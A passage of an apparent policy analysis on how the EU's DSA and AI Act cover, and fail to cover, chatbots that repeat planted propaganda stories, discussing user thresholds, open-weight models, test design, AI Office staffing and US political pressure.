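Under the DSA, a chatbot with 30 million EU users doesn't have to assess how it handles planted stories. Legislators set the threshold for the strictest duties at about a tenth of the EU's population because those duties are expensive and large services can do more damage. An EU-wide threshold works less well for elections, which are mostly national. A chatbot whose 20 million users were all French voters would reach about two-fifths of the French electorate of roughly 49 million but still be far below the threshold.

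The Commission can close part of this gap by designating more chatbots. If a search engine provider publishes no user numbers, Article 24 of the DSA lets the Commission and the national coordinators demand them, so they could already ask Google for the Gemini app's numbers. A company might refuse on the grounds that its chatbot is not a search engine, but the Commission could then get a ruling on that question.

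A separate threshold for each country would deal with the French example, but it would require legislation and bring in many smaller services whose audits might cost more than they are worth. A lighter alternative would be to require providers of chatbots with fewer than 45 million users to run a short test before national elections and publish the results.

### Answers without a web search

If the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, as Stan reads it, OpenAI does not have to assess false claims that its model learned in training. Search users are "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

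The better reading is that OpenAI must assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system". The Commission can test this reading without a new law by asking OpenAI to explain any omission from its first assessment. But if OpenAI challenged that request in court, a ruling could take years. The Commission could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating its view before the duties begin in January, while OpenAI can still include the chat function's answers with little extra work.

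### Models behind other companies' products

A model can reach a large audience through hundreds of small products. If 200 publishers each ran a chatbot on the same model, and each chatbot had 300,000 users, the model would have 60 million users (assuming no overlap), but none of the chatbots would come near the DSA's threshold.

Supervision is also split between national authorities and the AI Office. In case B, the national authority can't easily inspect the supplier's model, and the AI Office has no direct authority over the publisher's choice of search tool. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus acknowledges delays in setting up the national system of supervision.

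The AI Act's upper-tier duties apply to a model however people reach it, and Article 88 lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. These provisions help with manipulation, but they give a publisher no right to know how often its supplier's model relies on a single website.

The Commission could address this by updating the list of information that suppliers must give their customers, which the Act allows as technology develops. Requiring suppliers to report their models' test results on planted stories would help publishers choose between models, and would add little work for suppliers once they had run the test.

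### Open-weight models

The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a model, but this doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. The firm in case C could therefore keep running its assistant with the plane story still in it. Many open-weight models also fall below the threshold for the upper tier, so their developers never had to assess manipulation.

It is uncertain how much this matters, since few audits cover these models. An assistant from a small firm also reaches far fewer people than ChatGPT. Open weights help supervision in one way, because anyone can test the model without the developer's permission and repeat the test on exactly the same version.

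Public testing is therefore a more realistic remedy than recalls. The AI Office or a national authority could test the most popular open-weight models on planted stories and publish the results, so that small firms could avoid the worst models. Developers can also remove known propaganda from the training data, as TildeOpen's developers did, which is easier than correcting a model later.

### Companies outside the GPAI Code

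Article 55 binds companies such as Meta and DeepSeek whether or not they sign the GPAI Code, so refusing to sign creates no legal gap. Christoph adds that the Commission has promised signatories more trust, while companies outside the Code can expect more information requests and must give more detail.

But companies that haven't signed the Code are harder to supervise. The AI Office can hold a signatory to a specific promise, such as defining measurable tiers for manipulation. For a non-signatory, it must first establish that Article 55 requires something similar. Collecting a fine from a Chinese developer with no assets in the EU may also be difficult.

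The Commission can make staying outside the Code less attractive by sending those extra requests. Christoph suggests starting with requests to all signatories, which would show whether they are keeping their promises. Such requests seem equally important for manipulation, because OpenAI signed the Code but its public framework defines no risk tiers for manipulation.

Most models from before August 2025 also escape enforcement until August 2027, whether or not their providers signed.

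### No agreed measure of repetition

Published estimates of how often chatbots repeat propaganda range from 5% to about 70%, so a regulator can't easily show that a chatbot does so too often. A company facing a fine would cite the audit most favorable to it.

Neither law requires a maximum error rate. Under the DSA, the Commission would examine whether OpenAI identified the risk and took reasonable steps, and it can do this without a single official error rate. But Article 35 also requires those steps to be effective, and judging that takes some consistent measurement before and after they are taken.

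The measurement must also use enough questions. If one chatbot states planted claims as true in 10% of answers and another in 15%, a tester would need about 690 questions for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In its 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked each chatbot 45 questions, which is enough to find a serious problem but not to rank similar products. A tester needs even more questions if several concern the same claim, because the answers aren't independent.

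A shared test could use fixed scoring rules and separate the results for widely debunked claims from those for data voids. Its questions would have to change regularly, or companies could train their chatbots to pass it. The Commission could ask the Scientific Panel to design the test and OpenAI's auditor to use it. The test wouldn't settle how many wrong answers are acceptable, but companies and regulators could argue about that using the same numbers.

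### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office has 145 staff, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its regulation and compliance team has 34 and its safety team 38. If the expert chairs of the GPAI Code are right that about 5 to 15 providers belong in the upper tier, those two teams have roughly 5 to 14 people for each provider. Fewer will be available in practice, because the teams must also deal with copyright, all the other general-purpose models, and now the chatbots that the Digital Omnibus transferred to the AI Office.

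The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. The Digital Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no number, and it does not change the budget procedure. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its work on a breach from the company responsible, appoint outside experts, and borrow investigators from national authorities. It can't keep the fines, which go to the general EU budget.

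More staff may not mean more work on disinformation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and suggested starting with cyber risks. She also warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control. With so few staff, these priorities are sensible, since a model that hacks other companies is a more urgent problem than one that treats EUInfo as a reliable source. The DSA team is therefore more likely to take up planted stories.

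### Two laws that can each defer to the other

ChatGPT falls under both laws, and the officials enforcing each have a reason to wait for those enforcing the other. Officials who enforce the AI Act can rely on the presumption in recital 118 that a designated service's DSA assessment covers the model's risks. Officials who enforce the DSA could treat an answer that ChatGPT draws from its training as a matter for the AI Office.

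The Digital Omnibus reduces this danger by putting the DSA assessment first. Both teams also work in the same Commission department, so they can quickly agree on who takes a case if they want to.

Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, officials can use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If OpenAI told the AI Office that its model often trusts lone websites, the DSA team couldn't use that reply against OpenAI without its consent, though it could ask the same question under the DSA. The rule protects companies from having evidence they supplied for one purpose used for another, but it takes officials more time, which is scarce before an election.

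The Commission could publish a short agreement that assigns planted stories to the DSA team and tailored manipulation to the AI Office. However, this division would leave no team responsible for planted stories involving companies below the DSA's threshold.

National authorities can also refer a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office if the AI Office alone supervises the chatbot. It then has up to four months to tell them whether it will act. That is reasonable for a complicated case, but Le Chat was repeating the plane story within weeks of its publication.

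### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies the Commission would have to confront are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department also put pressure on individuals by imposing visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI produced some of the best evidence on how chatbots handle data voids, so such bans could discourage the outside research that regulators depend on.

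There is no clear proof that this pressure has stopped a case. The Commission fined X and Google, and it designated ChatGPT a few weeks after Trump's warning. But deterrence would mostly show up as investigations that never began or took longer than necessary, and outsiders can't tell those from cases delayed by a lack of staff.

The Commission is exposed to political pressure because it both enforces these laws and negotiates trade with the United States. An independent agency would separate the two jobs, though it would need new legislation and could still face pressure. National regulators could take the cases instead, but Christoph points out that splitting data protection enforcement among 27 countries has made it slow and uneven.
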